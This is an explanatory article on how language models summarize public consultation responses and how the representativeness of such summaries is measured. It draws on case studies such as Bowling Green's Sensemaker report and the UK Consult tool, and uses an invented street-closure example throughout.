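# Automated summaries of diverse opinions and how their representativeness is measured

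## What it means for a summary to represent many opinions

Automated opinion summarization uses software to condense many people's written opinions on a question into one short text. The software is now usually a large language model, a program that has learned to write fluently from huge amounts of text. Governments use these models to summarize replies to public consultations, and operators of online discussion platforms use them to show participants where a debate stands. Decision-makers then read the summary, often instead of the original opinions.

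The task involves a question, a set of opinions (each one person's free-text answer) and a summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which introduced DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions and human ratings, expresses this as S = M(q, O), where q is the question, O = {o₁, …, oₙ} is the set of opinions given to the model M, and S is the summary. Most of the disagreement in this field is about how much of any single opinion oᵢ the summary must preserve, which the formula doesn't specify.

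### Why nobody reads everything

US federal agencies must invite public comment on proposed rules and consider the comments before finalizing the rules. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. The Federal Communications Commission's 2017 docket on internet regulation alone drew 25 million, many of them from campaigns that handed out a template. Reading that docket at ten seconds a comment would take one person about 35 years of full-time work. At least seven federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyze comments.

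Smaller consultations have the same problem. Britain holds around 500 a year, and analysis by hand takes months and can cost £100,000 per consultation, according to the government page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. To help with this, Britain has a tool called Consult, which is due for wider release in 2027. It sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector into themes in about two hours, and experts spent 22 hours checking the result, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Canada's innovation ministry, ISDE (2026), used four language models to process some 64,600 answers to a consultation on AI.

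Citizens' assemblies, in which a group of residents deliberates on a policy, need summaries during the discussion and a report afterwards. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) points out that in an online deliberation with tens of thousands of participants, each person sees only a small part of the debate, so the platform has to provide the overall view, which is infeasible to do by hand. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues on economic grounds that software can replace the teams of trained facilitators who would otherwise read, categorize and distill the contributions, and that each extra participant then costs little.

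Human analysis is also an imperfect standard for judging summaries. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, think it plausible that civil servants' own analysis loses information and introduces bias, because people cannot reliably process that much text. In the water review, two practiced groups of human reviewers agreed with each other only 55% of the time, while Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83% of the time. That comparison is skewed in Consult's favor, since a match with either group counts. The UK government also published F1 scores, which give a fairer comparison. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a reviewer adds wrong themes or misses right ones. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, while the two groups scored 0.74 against each other.

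### From camera reviews to language models

The techniques come from online shopping. *Mining and Summarizing Customer Reviews* (Hu and Liu, 2004) sorted review sentences by product feature and by whether they were positive or negative. Its sample summary of a digital camera lists 253 positive reviews of the picture quality and 6 negative ones, and each count links to the sentences behind it, so readers can still see what the six unhappy customers wrote. Most systems in the following years were "extractive", meaning they copied parts of the reviews and arranged them into a summary, as *Unsupervised Opinion Summarization with Content Planning* (2020) recounts. They usually chose what to copy by popularity. *OpinionDigest* (2020) describes the difficulty of extraction as finding the sentences closest to the most popular opinions.

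"Abstractive" systems, which write new sentences, appeared around 2010, according to *AaKOS* (2023), though the early ones still stitched together words from the source. Chu and Liu (2018), in *MeanSum*, produced fluent text with a program that turned each of eight reviews into a list of numbers, averaged the lists, and decoded the average into a new review. The result tended to match the average sentiment, but a rare view can disappear in such an average. Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018), in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, ran eight extractive programs on tweets by different social groups and found that the smaller groups mostly got less than their share of the summary. In tweets about the 2016 US election, 7% of the source was neutral, but one program picked 50 tweets, none of them neutral. Language models write far better prose, but Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026),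 in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, argue that they inherit this bias and often amplify it, so that majority positions dominate and the summary suggests agreement that does not exist.

### One street, four summaries

Take an invented case. A town asks whether it should close a street to cars, and 100 residents answer. Sixty are in favor, 25 are against because of disabled access, and 15 want a trial first. Suppose also that the supporters mostly write a line about traffic noise, while the opponents go into detail about parking, taxis and caregivers. Each of these four texts could claim to represent the 100:

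| Standard | Summary |
|---|---|
| Every view is mentioned | Some residents want the street closed to cars. Others object because of disabled access, and others want a trial first. |
| Space is proportional to support | Residents want the street closed to cars because traffic makes it noisy, and without traffic people could sit outside and talk in the evening. Others object that disabled people could not reach their homes. Some want a trial closure first. |
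| Each group is covered equally well | Supporters want relief from traffic noise. Opponents say disabled residents need parking by the door, room for adapted taxis and access for caregivers. Others want a trial first, with the results published. |
| Most people endorse the text | Close the street to cars for a six-month trial, keep access for disabled residents, and then decide. |

Mentioning every view is the least demanding of these. A similar idea in AI research is Overton pluralism, named after the "Overton window", the range of positions considered reasonable in public debate. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines a response as Overton-pluralistic if it contains all potentially reasonable answers, but acknowledges that the edge of the window may be hard to draw. For summaries, *Examining Bias in Opinion Summarisation Through the Perspective of Opinion Diversity* (Huang,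 Tian and colleagues, 2023) lists the distinct stances in the source and in the summary, then computes F1 between the two lists. A street summary that leaves out the trial contains no wrong stance (precision 1) and two of the three right ones (recall 2/3), so its F1 is 0.8. This measure ignores how many people hold each view. If 98 residents were in favor and one person held each of the other two views, the ideal summary would be the same, so a councilor reading it could not tell whether an objection came from one person or a quarter of the respondents.

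Dash and colleagues define proportional representation, which requires each group's share of the summary to equal its share of the input. The proportional text in the table, for example, has 40 words, of which 24, 10 and 6 go to the three positions. Dash and colleagues also define equal representation, which gives every group the same number of places whatever its size, and they decline to call either notion better. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) applies both notions to newly written text and allows any other target that a user prefers.

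Exact proportions are hard to hit in a short text, so Dash and colleagues borrow a tolerance from US employment regulation, under which no group's selection rate may fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. If the town quotes 20 of the 100 answers, strict proportionality gives the three groups 12, 5 and 3 quotations. Moving one quotation from the trial group to the first group makes the split 13, 5 and 2, and the selection rates become 21.7%, 20% and 13.3%. The trial group's rate is then 62% of the highest, so the group counts as under-represented.

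In the street example, proportional space stretches the supporters' one reason over 24 words and leaves out everything specific in the objections. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) criticizes the field's reliance on proportional representation and uses coverage instead, meaning how much of each opinion's content reaches the summary. If coverage has to be equal, the opponents, who are a quarter of the residents, get 17 of the 32 words because they had more to say. That looks right when the detail is about who can get to their front door, but less so when a lobby group has just sent in longer letters.

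Under the endorsement standard, a summary does not have to report what people said. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system of this kind, in which model agents (copies of a language model, each speaking for one participant) write and rank candidate statements, and a voting rule picks the winner. Suppose 50 of the supporters, 20 of the opponents and all 15 who asked for a trial would sign the compromise in the table. The compromise would get 85 signatures, against 60 for plain closure. But perhaps no resident wrote anything like it, and a council that reads only this sentence will not learn that there was a dispute. According to Lazar and Manuali, language models differ from ordinary voting methods because they can write a new option that more people will accept, while voting methods can only choose from a fixed list. They also note that plain summarization already involves selecting and aggregating,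 since someone or something has to group similar views.

There are intermediate options, such as a slate, a small set of statements that together represent the group. Criteria known as "justified representation" guarantee a place on the slate to any large enough group with a shared view. Grossi doesn't expect a single answer to what inclusion means on such a platform, and argues that the technology can earn confidence only if the chosen definition is spelled out. The street example supports this, since a town that asks only for a "representative" summary could mean any of four quite different texts.

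### Viewpoints, groups and the people who never wrote in

The discussion so far groups residents by opinion, but much of the early fairness research grouped people by identity, above all by gender and party. *Fairness for Whom?* (Shandilya, Dash and colleagues, 2021) tested whether readers care about the difference. Six annotators read 50 tweets about the 2016 election and 50 about the MeToo movement, then judged 15-tweet summaries whose balance the researchers had deliberately varied from entirely one-sided to even. For the election, the annotators' judgments of fairness followed the balance between pro-Republican and pro-Democratic tweets. For MeToo, their judgments were unrelated to the balance between male and female authors, and they explained them mostly by how well the summary represented the opinions. The annotators had not been told who wrote the tweets, and party is easy to guess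 from a tweet about Trump or Clinton, while gender is often hard to guess. Six people aged 18 to 30 are a small panel, but the result makes sense, because a street summary could quote men and women in proportion and still omit disabled access.

Huang and colleagues object that demographic balance also requires data that contributors may never have given. Groups still matter, though. Dash and colleagues had annotators compare MeToo tweets by men and by women, and the annotators found that the two sets mostly expressed different opinions. When identity and opinion are linked in this way, under-representing a group also suppresses its views.

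The people who respond to a consultation can also differ from the people the decision affects. *Lost in Translation* (2025) looked at who responded when three governments asked for comments on AI. In Australia, individuals made up 36% of respondents and firms 24%, with research institutions, non-profits and trade associations making up most of the rest. The mix differed considerably between the countries, partly because the governments had publicized their requests differently. A summarizer can't correct for this, and the metrics in this field measure only how well a summary represents the opinions it was given. A summary may be faithful to the 100 residents and still badly misrepresent the street if the people who depend on a car to leave the house were also the least likely to hear about the consultation. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) raises the same problem for any system that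 tries to mirror the spread of opinion, because somebody has to choose the population first, and existing inequalities have already shaped whose opinions appear in the data.

### Informativeness, neutrality and how software scores them

A summary can represent everyone's opinions and still be useless or slanted, so evaluators usually score other qualities too. DeliberationBank's raters judged representativeness, informativeness, neutrality and fitness for policy use.

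Informativeness is the amount of distinct, detailed content in the text. "Opponents want parking within reach of disabled residents' doors and a place where adapted taxis can stop" is more informative than a line about "various concerns". Neutrality means avoiding slanted wording and treating the positions equally. "Sixty residents back the sensible plan to close the street, while 25 complain about access" fails on both counts, even though its numbers are correct.

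Human raters are slow and expensive, and two tools often stand in for them. One is the embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text in such a way that texts with similar meaning lie close together; Chu and Liu's averaged lists were embeddings. Real ones have hundreds of numbers, none of which means anything readable by itself. Software typically compares two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

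cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A simplified version of the street example shows how this can mislead. Suppose an embedding has only three numbers, one per view, so that support is (1, 0, 0), the access objection is (0, 1, 0) and the wish for a trial is (0, 0, 1). The average over all 100 residents is (0.60, 0.25, 0.15). A summary that contains only the case for closure, (1, 0, 0), ignores 40 residents but has a similarity of 0.90 to that average, while one that gives all three views equal weight, (1, 1, 1), has a similarity of 0.87. Huang and colleagues found a similar problem with tweets about COVID-19: greater similarity to the source did not mean that a summary covered its range of opinions. It is safer to use embeddings to sort the source into clusters of similar sentences and check each cluster separately, as *ThreadSumm* (2026) does with five clusters per discussion, so that covering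 a popular view cannot make up for omitting another.

The other tool is the model judge, a language model that scores texts in place of a person. It receives the question, one resident's opinion, the summary and the instructions a human rater would get, and it returns a rating, for instance from 1 to 5. Judges can take account of wording and argument that cosine similarity misses. But in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the scores of general-purpose models never reached a correlation of 0.4 with human scores, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. A high rating from such a judge is therefore weak evidence that the 25 opponents would recognize their own objection in the summary.

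## How thousands of comments become one summary

Developers usually summarize a large consultation in several steps rather than giving a language model all the comments at once. Software or moderators remove duplicates, a model finds topics and sorts the comments into them, a program identifies points of agreement and disagreement, a model writes the summary with citations, and people check the result. Any of these steps can lose a view, and later steps can't easily recover it because they work with what the earlier ones kept.

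Bowling Green, Kentucky, is a well-documented case. In early 2025 the surrounding Warren County asked residents what the area should look like in 2050. Residents answered on Polis, an open-source website where people post short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google, processed the statements with Sensemaker, its open-source summarizing software, which runs on Google's Gemini models. About 2,000 Bowling Green residents had already used Polis in 2018 to find local issues they agreed on, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Townhall meeting in Kentucky turns tables on polarization*. Small and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, later tried Anthropic's language model Claude on Polis conversations and found that the limit on how much text it could take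 in at once affected the quality of the results.

Sources differ on how many people took part. Polygraph's *We Asked. You answered*, the public report on the conversation, counts 7,890 residents who cast 1,034,868 votes. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) gives "nearly 8,000", and Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* gives "7,700+". Albergotti (2025), in *Jigsaw CEO Yasmin Green on the power of AI in polling*, describes a 4,000-person town hall, which may confuse the number of participants with the number of statements, 3,940. Polygraph's figure is the most exact and comes from the report that released the data. By that count, the average participant voted on about 131 statements, or 3% of them, and the average statement got about 263 votes.

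### Removing duplicates

Horowitz (2025) reports in *BG 2050* that a week before the Bowling Green conversation closed, residents had submitted about 5,500 statements and moderators had kept nearly 3,500. They removed the rest mainly because they were redundant. Removing duplicates does little harm on Polis, where votes measure support and one copy of an idea is enough to vote on. But a moderator might mistake "close the street at weekends" for a repeat of "close the street" and remove the only statement of a milder position.

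Nobody votes in an ordinary consultation, so the only sign of how much support a view has is the number of people who wrote in with it. Suppose 40 of the 60 supporters in the street example sent the same letter from a cycling group's website. If the town keeps one copy, the count becomes 21 in favor, 25 against and 15 for a trial, making the opponents the largest group. If it keeps all 40, a group with a good mailing list can dominate the summary. It seems better to keep one copy of the text with the number of senders, along with anything a sender added by hand, since a personal paragraph at the end of a template may be the letter's only original evidence. When Britain's Incubator for AI, the government team behind Consult, processed a consultation on disability benefits, it sorted the answers from a campaign website separately.

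### Finding topics and sorting comments into them

Sensemaker prompts Gemini to list the conversation's topics and subtopics, then sends it the statements in batches to assign each to one or more topics. Bowling Green's ideas ended up in 12 topics and 70 subtopics. When Jigsaw reran the sorting, comments went into the same topics about 90% of the time. At that rate, a second run would put nearly 400 of Bowling Green's ideas in different topics.

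How finely the software divides topics also affects their ranking. If "disabled access" is one theme, it ranks second with 25 residents. If the model splits it into parking (10), taxis (8) and caregivers (7), each part ranks below the trial, which 15 residents want. Sensemaker's report has a section on the five subtopics with the most statements, so a split like this can push a concern out of the part busy people read.

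The Consult software finds themes across all the responses and condenses the long list into a shorter one. Officials approve the shorter list before a language model assigns themes to each response. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) examines this process in a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. The officials who reviewed the output added the label "Other" to 14% of responses, often because the response gave a reason missing from the list. Consult used "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", so Consult had recorded people with an unlisted reason as having given none. Some of the 793 were reviewers' mistakes or a catch-all for negative comments. But when the reviewers went back, they found that the original long list had covered most of these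 responses. The views had been lost when the list was condensed. The officials had taken part in that step, and later said they should have changed the software's themes less.

The UK Department for Transport built a similar tool with the Alan Turing Institute that keeps a separate list of rare themes that may matter for policy. Across four live projects, officials approved 480 main themes and 749 rare ones, according to the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025). The separate list keeps unusual points from being dropped at the first stage, but it also gives people more to read.

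### Choosing points of agreement by vote

Within each subtopic, Sensemaker uses the counts of agree, disagree and pass votes to select the statements that show agreement or disagreement most clearly. A statement's wording affects this selection only through the earlier sorting into topics. The language model only describes the statements already selected, so the summary is less likely to favor those the model would rate as reasonable.

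Voting can also reveal broad support for an idea that few people mention. If one resident writes that adapted taxis must still be able to stop in the street, and 90 of the 100 residents agree, the statement qualifies as common ground. A system that counts texts would record it as a theme with one mention.

Statements with fewer than 20 votes don't qualify. Jigsaw reasonably argues that, without this threshold, two votes in favor could pass for broad support. But the rule also disqualifies a late statement with 15 votes, all in favor, just as it does one that nobody noticed. Bowling Green's organizers reduced this problem by reserving the final week for voting. The average of 263 votes per statement is far above the threshold, though some statements may have had many fewer.

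A vote total doesn't show who disagreed. A proposal that 85 residents like and 15 reject looks like common ground even if the 15 are the street's only wheelchair users. Bowling Green's organizers stored no demographic data, so nobody can check whether its results hide a split like this. Sensemaker labels each subtopic's agreement as "high", "moderately high", "moderately low" or "low" by comparing it with the other subtopics, so people may have agreed on quite a lot in a "low" subtopic, just less than in others.

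### Drafting and citations

Sensemaker uses the text of the comments, but not the votes, to write up to five themes per subtopic. It then summarizes the themes for each topic and combines those summaries into an overview, which doesn't draw on the sections about agreement and disagreement. In Polygraph's report, for example, the AI-written highlights mention statements in favor of moving to renewable energy, but a reader can't tell from that sentence whether most voters liked the idea. Some systems at least give the model the number of people who raised each theme.

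The same highlights appear to omit a subtopic. Under "Equity & Inclusion," the report lists 32 ideas each on cultural diversity and on immigrants and refugees, 21 each on racial equity and on LGBTQ+ support, and 18 each on accessibility and on economic empowerment. The highlight for this topic mentions all of these except LGBTQ+ support, unless "welcoming and inclusive community" is meant to cover it. Size can't explain the omission, since the highlight includes two smaller subtopics. The full chart still lists LGBTQ+ support.

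Sensemaker attaches citations to its points of agreement and disagreement, and readers can open each citation to see the original statement and its votes. This is a good defense against invented claims, but it doesn't reveal omissions, because only views that the summary mentions have citations.

Jigsaw surveyed local leaders afterwards, and 90% said the report helped them better understand what the community wants, according to Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation*. They also estimated that it saved them 28 days of work on average. This suggests the report was useful, but leaders who hadn't read the comments themselves would have struggled to notice what it left out.

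### How accurate is the sorting?

The UK government has published detailed evaluations of Consult. In Scotland, six officials divided up the responses and checked each one against the themes Consult had chosen, ticking or unticking themes as needed. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), which covered the disability benefits consultation, was much larger, with 125 reviewers and 87,738 reviewed responses. In its first phase, two people separately reviewed the same 1,000 responses to each of 17 questions. In the second, one person reviewed up to 5,000 responses per question.

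| Comparison | Identical themes | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Consult and a reviewer, Scotland | 60% | 0.76 |
| Consult and a reviewer, disability benefits | 73% | 0.816 |
| Two reviewers, disability benefits | 65% | 0.710 |

The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult's sorting is at least as good as a human process. The figures don't quite support this, because the reviewers saw Consult's labels before making their own decisions. A reviewer who is tired or unsure leaves the labels alone, and that counts as agreement with Consult. Two reviewers who edit the same labels will also tend to differ more from each other than from the labels they started with. If each independently leaves 73% of responses alone, both leave the same response alone only 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73). Consult could therefore score above the human benchmark even if it sorts responses no better than the reviewers do.

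The Department for Transport tested its own tool in two ways. When human analysts worked without seeing the tool's output, the tool found 75% of their themes and scored an F1 of 0.75 for assigning themes to responses. When officials started from the tool's output and corrected it, the figures were 90% and 0.93. The two tests mostly used different data, so not all of the gap comes from officials seeing the tool's output first, but the figures from the first test are safer to quote.

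Even so, the blind results are fairly good. The department measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. On each of the eight questions that crowd workers had labeled, the tool's agreement with the workers was 0.02 to 0.05 higher than the workers' agreement with each other. Two professional researchers who had built their list of themes together scored 0.77 against the tool's 0.60, though on only 50 responses. The tool seems to be about as consistent as a trained crowd worker and perhaps less consistent than a specialist team.

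Consult missed themes more often than it wrongly added them. In the disability benefits data, reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498. The main themes moved by only half a place in the ranking on average, but that test left out every theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, so it doesn't measure the effect on minority opinions. Reviewers also marked 4.5% of responses as containing a point outside the approved list. On 70,738 responses, that is about 3,200 that the theme counts would partly miss. The rate was almost the same for disabled respondents (4.41%) and non-disabled respondents (4.39%).

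Checking every response takes time, even at the median of 19 seconds that these reviewers spent on each, and officials in Scotland said they would rather not do it. The Department for Transport has staff read a random sample instead. In its worked example, with 5,000 responses and 15 themes, reading 120 responses gives 95% confidence that every theme turns up at least once, assuming each appears in at least 5% of responses. The sample has about a 30% chance of missing a point that 1% of people make (50 people here), and an 89% chance of missing one that five people make. Sampling is a reasonable way to check the main themes, but finding rare ones requires searching all the responses.

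### Different models find different themes

All these tests compare one system with people. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) instead gave the same 1,260 comments to four models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium. The comments concerned a US rule on which foods stores must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. Each model had to classify each comment as supporting or opposing the rule and label its main argument in a word or two.

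The four models identified support and opposition equally well, with average accuracies between 93% and 96% on 150 comments that the researchers had labeled. But when they identified the arguments, all four agreed on only 1.4% of comments, and they produced three or four different themes for 78%.

That 1.4% probably exaggerates the disagreement. The models were free to invent labels, and although the researchers grouped similar ones, "small store burden" and "inventory waste" can both describe one shopkeeper's complaint. In a stricter test, every model used the same 17 categories, which experts had drawn up for these comments. Full agreement rose to 29.9%. The models split between two categories on 49% of comments, and on the rest they disagreed more deeply or on the stance itself. Accuracy on themes ranged from 70% for Gemini to 41% for Mistral, even though their accuracy on stance was almost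 identical.

An agency that tests models only on how well they identify who is for and who is against could therefore choose either model, and the two would give different accounts of people's reasons. Najera and colleagues argue that a fixed list of categories hides disagreement without resolving it, because many comments make more than one argument. If a resident writes "my mother's caregiver has nowhere to park", the comment is about parking, disability and care, and a rule that allows only one label drops two of them. Consult and the Department for Transport's tool allow several themes per response, which should help. Najera and colleagues suggest running several models, keeping all their labels and having people read the comments where the models disagree. The department also runs several models but takes a majority vote, which improved its scores but discards labels that only a minority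 of the models chose.

### Input order and length

Language models often give less attention to material in the middle of a long input than to material near the start or end, so a person's place in the file can affect whether the summary includes them. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) tested this in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, using 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates. Five models summarized each debate. Another model then tried to reconstruct what each speaker had said using only the summary, which was impossible if the summary had ignored that speaker. The researchers compared each reconstruction with the original speech.

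When the models summarized a debate in one pass, they generally represented speakers in the middle less well. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 represented early speakers best, while two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favored speakers at the end and left out many of the middle speakers completely. GPT-5 showed no clear dip in the middle and represented later speakers only slightly worse. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention didn't significantly change the effect of speaking order.

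Summarizing in stages helped reduce the order effect. In the simpler version, the model summarized each speech separately under fixed headings (issue, position, argument, proposal) and then combined these notes. A longer version added a stage in which the model summarized all the notes under each heading together before writing the final text. The longer version reduced the order effect in all five models. The simpler one was less reliable, and in the two small models it made the dip in accuracy for speakers in the middle steeper. In both Claude models and GPT-5, the longer version made summaries somewhat less accurate for the opening speakers and more accurate for those in the middle. Gaps between languages and between political groups remained.

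The current version of DeliberationBank, by contrast, finds no meaningful effect of input order on its summaries, although an earlier abstract reported one. Both studies may be right, because they measure different things. Cunningham and colleagues check whether each named speaker appears in the summary. In DeliberationBank, people answer a shared question, and the summary doesn't have to name anyone. Many people may give the same answer, so if a model skips one person's answer, another person's may well supply the same point.

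In the street example, suppose that the 100 answers are in random order and the model ignores the middle 40. The chance that it misses all 15 residents who want a trial is less than one in a million. The chance of missing a view is 6% if three people hold it and 40% if only one does, as with the unusual objection. An average score over all residents would hardly reflect the loss of that objection. Models differ, as the results for GPT-5 and Gemma 3 show, and newer ones may have less trouble with the middle of a text.

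Length probably adds to the difference. A parliamentary debate is a series of prepared speeches, each with several arguments, so a summary has to leave out more of it than of 100 one-line answers. Summarizing in stages helps because each step handles less text, but each stage also cuts material. A rare objection can be dropped from the notes, the topic summary or the overview. In Bowling Green, the 21 ideas on LGBTQ+ support were kept during sorting but apparently left out of the highlights.

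Comments are seldom in random order. Letters from a campaign tend to arrive together, and a file sorted by date or by type of respondent can put a whole group in the middle. To deal with this, the Department for Transport's tool goes through the responses several times and shuffles them before each pass, so an answer in the middle on one pass will probably be somewhere else on the next.

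## Deciding what counts before the text is written

A language model that summarizes 100 answers in a paragraph determines how much each view counts while it chooses the words. The weighting, called aggregation, is recorded only in the paragraph itself, so a town can't check it separately. The alternative is to set the weights first and use the model only for the writing. Sensemaker does this for its points of agreement, which it selects by vote. In most consultations, though, people send only text, so the weights have to be derived from that text.

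Aghaebe and colleagues attribute much of the false consensus in summaries to aggregation, where the model drops dissenting views that were in its input. Researchers have limited the model's control over this step to different degrees, by choosing which opinions it reads, making it count them before it writes, or working out a verdict that it only has to put into words.

### Choosing a sample for the model to read

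Marozzo and Iannicelli (2026), in *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 small samples that resembled the full set of opinions. Classifiers first label every opinion by sentiment, emotion and topic, and political posts also by the candidate they support. Each label then gets places in proportion to its share:

places for label c = round(N × share of c)

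With a sample of N = 20, the three positions on the street get 12, 5 and 3 places. The simplest sampler, Knapsack, ranks the opinions by how often they use the main topic words, then works down the list and takes each one unless one of its labels has no places left. Knapsack-KL also calculates how much each candidate would shift the sample's mix of labels away from the original mix. KDE, the slowest, compares the full spread of the classifiers' probabilities and considers every remaining opinion at each step. For anyone rebuilding the last two, there is a discrepancy in the source, because relevance dominates the early choices in the description but the late ones in the published formula.

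The test data were about 10,000 Amazon reviews of 100 electronics products, Tripadvisor reviews of New York hotels, and posts on X about the 2024 US election. When selecting 20 opinions, the samplers recovered the topics of the full set with an average F1 of 0.65 to 0.68, compared with 0.57 for a random sample. Summaries of the samplers' selections had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.87 with a summary of all the opinions, compared with 0.77 for summaries of a random sample. Sampling reduced the model's input text by about 97.5%.

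The samplers favor long reviews, so GPT-5 got roughly a third more text from them than from a random 20. The extra text can't fully explain the higher similarity, because five Amazon reviews chosen by KDE produced a similarity of 0.82, while 20 random ones produced 0.76. Topic labels seem to matter most. When KDE balanced only sentiment, its topic F1 was 0.56, no better than chance, and adding topics raised it to 0.66. Similarly, a sample of street answers could include the right number of opponents but nobody who mentions taxis.

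The similarity score has a weakness as evidence of fairness because it compares sample-based summaries with the model's own summary of the full input. If that summary omits the trial, a sample-based summary scores higher by omitting it too.

Rounding is a bigger problem for minority opinions. With 20 places, an opinion held by one resident in 100 is entitled to 0.2 of a place, which rounds to zero, so Knapsack rejects that resident's answer because the label is "full". A random sample would give it a one-in-five chance. Any label below 2.5% gets no places, so in a consultation with 5,000 responses, this rule could exclude a view that 100 people share. A larger sample would help, as would reserving one place for each rare label.

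Sampling also controls only what goes in. After reading 12, 5 and 3 answers, the model can still write a paragraph about traffic noise.

### Making the model count first

In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) keep every opinion in the prompt but ask the model to count the positive and negative reviews before writing a balanced summary that reflects those numbers. They borrowed the idea from psychology, specifically the finding that people reason better about "how many out of 100" than about abstract probabilities. They tried the prompt alone, with an instruction to be fair, with the role of "an unbiased person", and with a request to think step by step. They also tried a team of model agents, in which one writes, one counts the opinions separately, a judge compares the draft with the counts, and a senior editor revises it.

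They used 900 sets of eight Amazon reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. A third of the sets were evenly split, and the rest were split 75–25 in one direction or the other. One of their scores measures the gap between the mix of views in the summary and the mix in the source, with 0 as a perfect match. These are the gaps for reviews when the model had to think step by step, first without counting and then with it:

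| Model | Mostly positive reviews | Mostly negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.16 → 0.13 | 0.54 → 0.51 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.13 → 0.10 | 0.45 → 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.47 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.13 → 0.12 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 → 0.13 | 0.41 → 0.46 |

Counting helped the GPT models a little. But the gap was three to four times as large when most reviews were negative, and counting hardly reduced it. The models may be softening criticism, although a classifier that misclassifies negative sentences would produce the same pattern. Tweet summaries showed a similar imbalance. Without counting, the gap was 0.55 to 0.62 when most tweets were Republican and 0.11 to 0.14 when most were Democratic. On a cruder pass-or-fail score, 64% to 67% of the tweet summaries were rated unfair with or without REFER. Two thirds of the sets were lopsided, so the method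 probably made very few of their summaries fair.

Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, sometimes didn't count the reviews. In one example with eight reviews, the 70B version began by reporting four positive and four negative reviews, while the 8B version began with "mixed reviews". The 8B summaries also varied so much in length that Huang and colleagues left the model out of their closer analysis.

The team of agents had mixed results. Its comparison version apparently kept the counter, judge and editor, and removed only the writer's instruction to count. On reviews, that version did about as well as a plain prompt with the GPT models and clearly worse with Llama 8B. When the writer also had to count, GPT-3.5's gap on mostly negative reviews fell from 0.54 to 0.43, the largest improvement of any model on those sets. Giving the writer the numbers before it starts may help more than having a judge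 check them afterwards, though on tweets the judge and editor did seem to help some models.

The researchers got the fairest summaries from a different prompt, which included the true counts. They treat this result as an upper limit because users seldom have those counts. A government that has already sorted its responses into themes does have approximate counts, with some errors, and could put "60 in favor, 25 against, 15 for a trial" in the prompt. The categories still have to be right. If the town counts only "for" and "against", the 15 residents who want a trial are counted on a side they didn't choose.

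### Merging opinions into one verdict

Belief merging takes the weighing away from the writing model altogether. It comes from logic and computer science, where it combines contradictory sets of statements into one consistent set. Aghaebe and colleagues apply it to film reviews. A large model, Qwen2.5-72B, reads each review and records whether the critic was positive (1) or negative (0) about seven aspects: plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success. A possible verdict w is then a string of seven ones and zeros, and there are 128 of them. The program measures how far each verdict lies from each critic c, adds up the distances, and keeps the verdict with the smallest total:

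d(w, c) = Σⱼ |wⱼ − cⱼ|

D(w) = Σ_c d(w, c)

w* = arg min D(w)

Here j runs over the aspects, and the program skips any aspect a critic didn't mention. When the values are only ones and zeros, d is the Hamming distance, the number of aspects on which the verdict and the critic differ. A language model, which isn't given the reviews, then turns each part of the winning verdict into a sentence and combines the sentences into a paragraph.

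Two aspects are enough to work through the street example by hand: whether to close the street, and whether to hold a trial first. Suppose every resident has a view on both. The 60 supporters want closure without a trial (1, 0), the 25 opponents want neither (0, 0), and the other 15 accept closure if a trial comes first (1, 1).

| Verdict | 60 supporters | 25 opponents | 15 for a trial | Total distance |
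|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close, no trial (1, 0) | 0 | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Keep open, no trial (0, 0) | 60 | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| Close, after a trial (1, 1) | 60 | 50 | 0 | 110 |
| Keep open, but hold a trial (0, 1) | 120 | 25 | 15 | 160 |

The winning option is closure without a trial, which is what the 60 supporters asked for. The verdict does not show that 40 people wanted something else.

### Is this different from majority voting?

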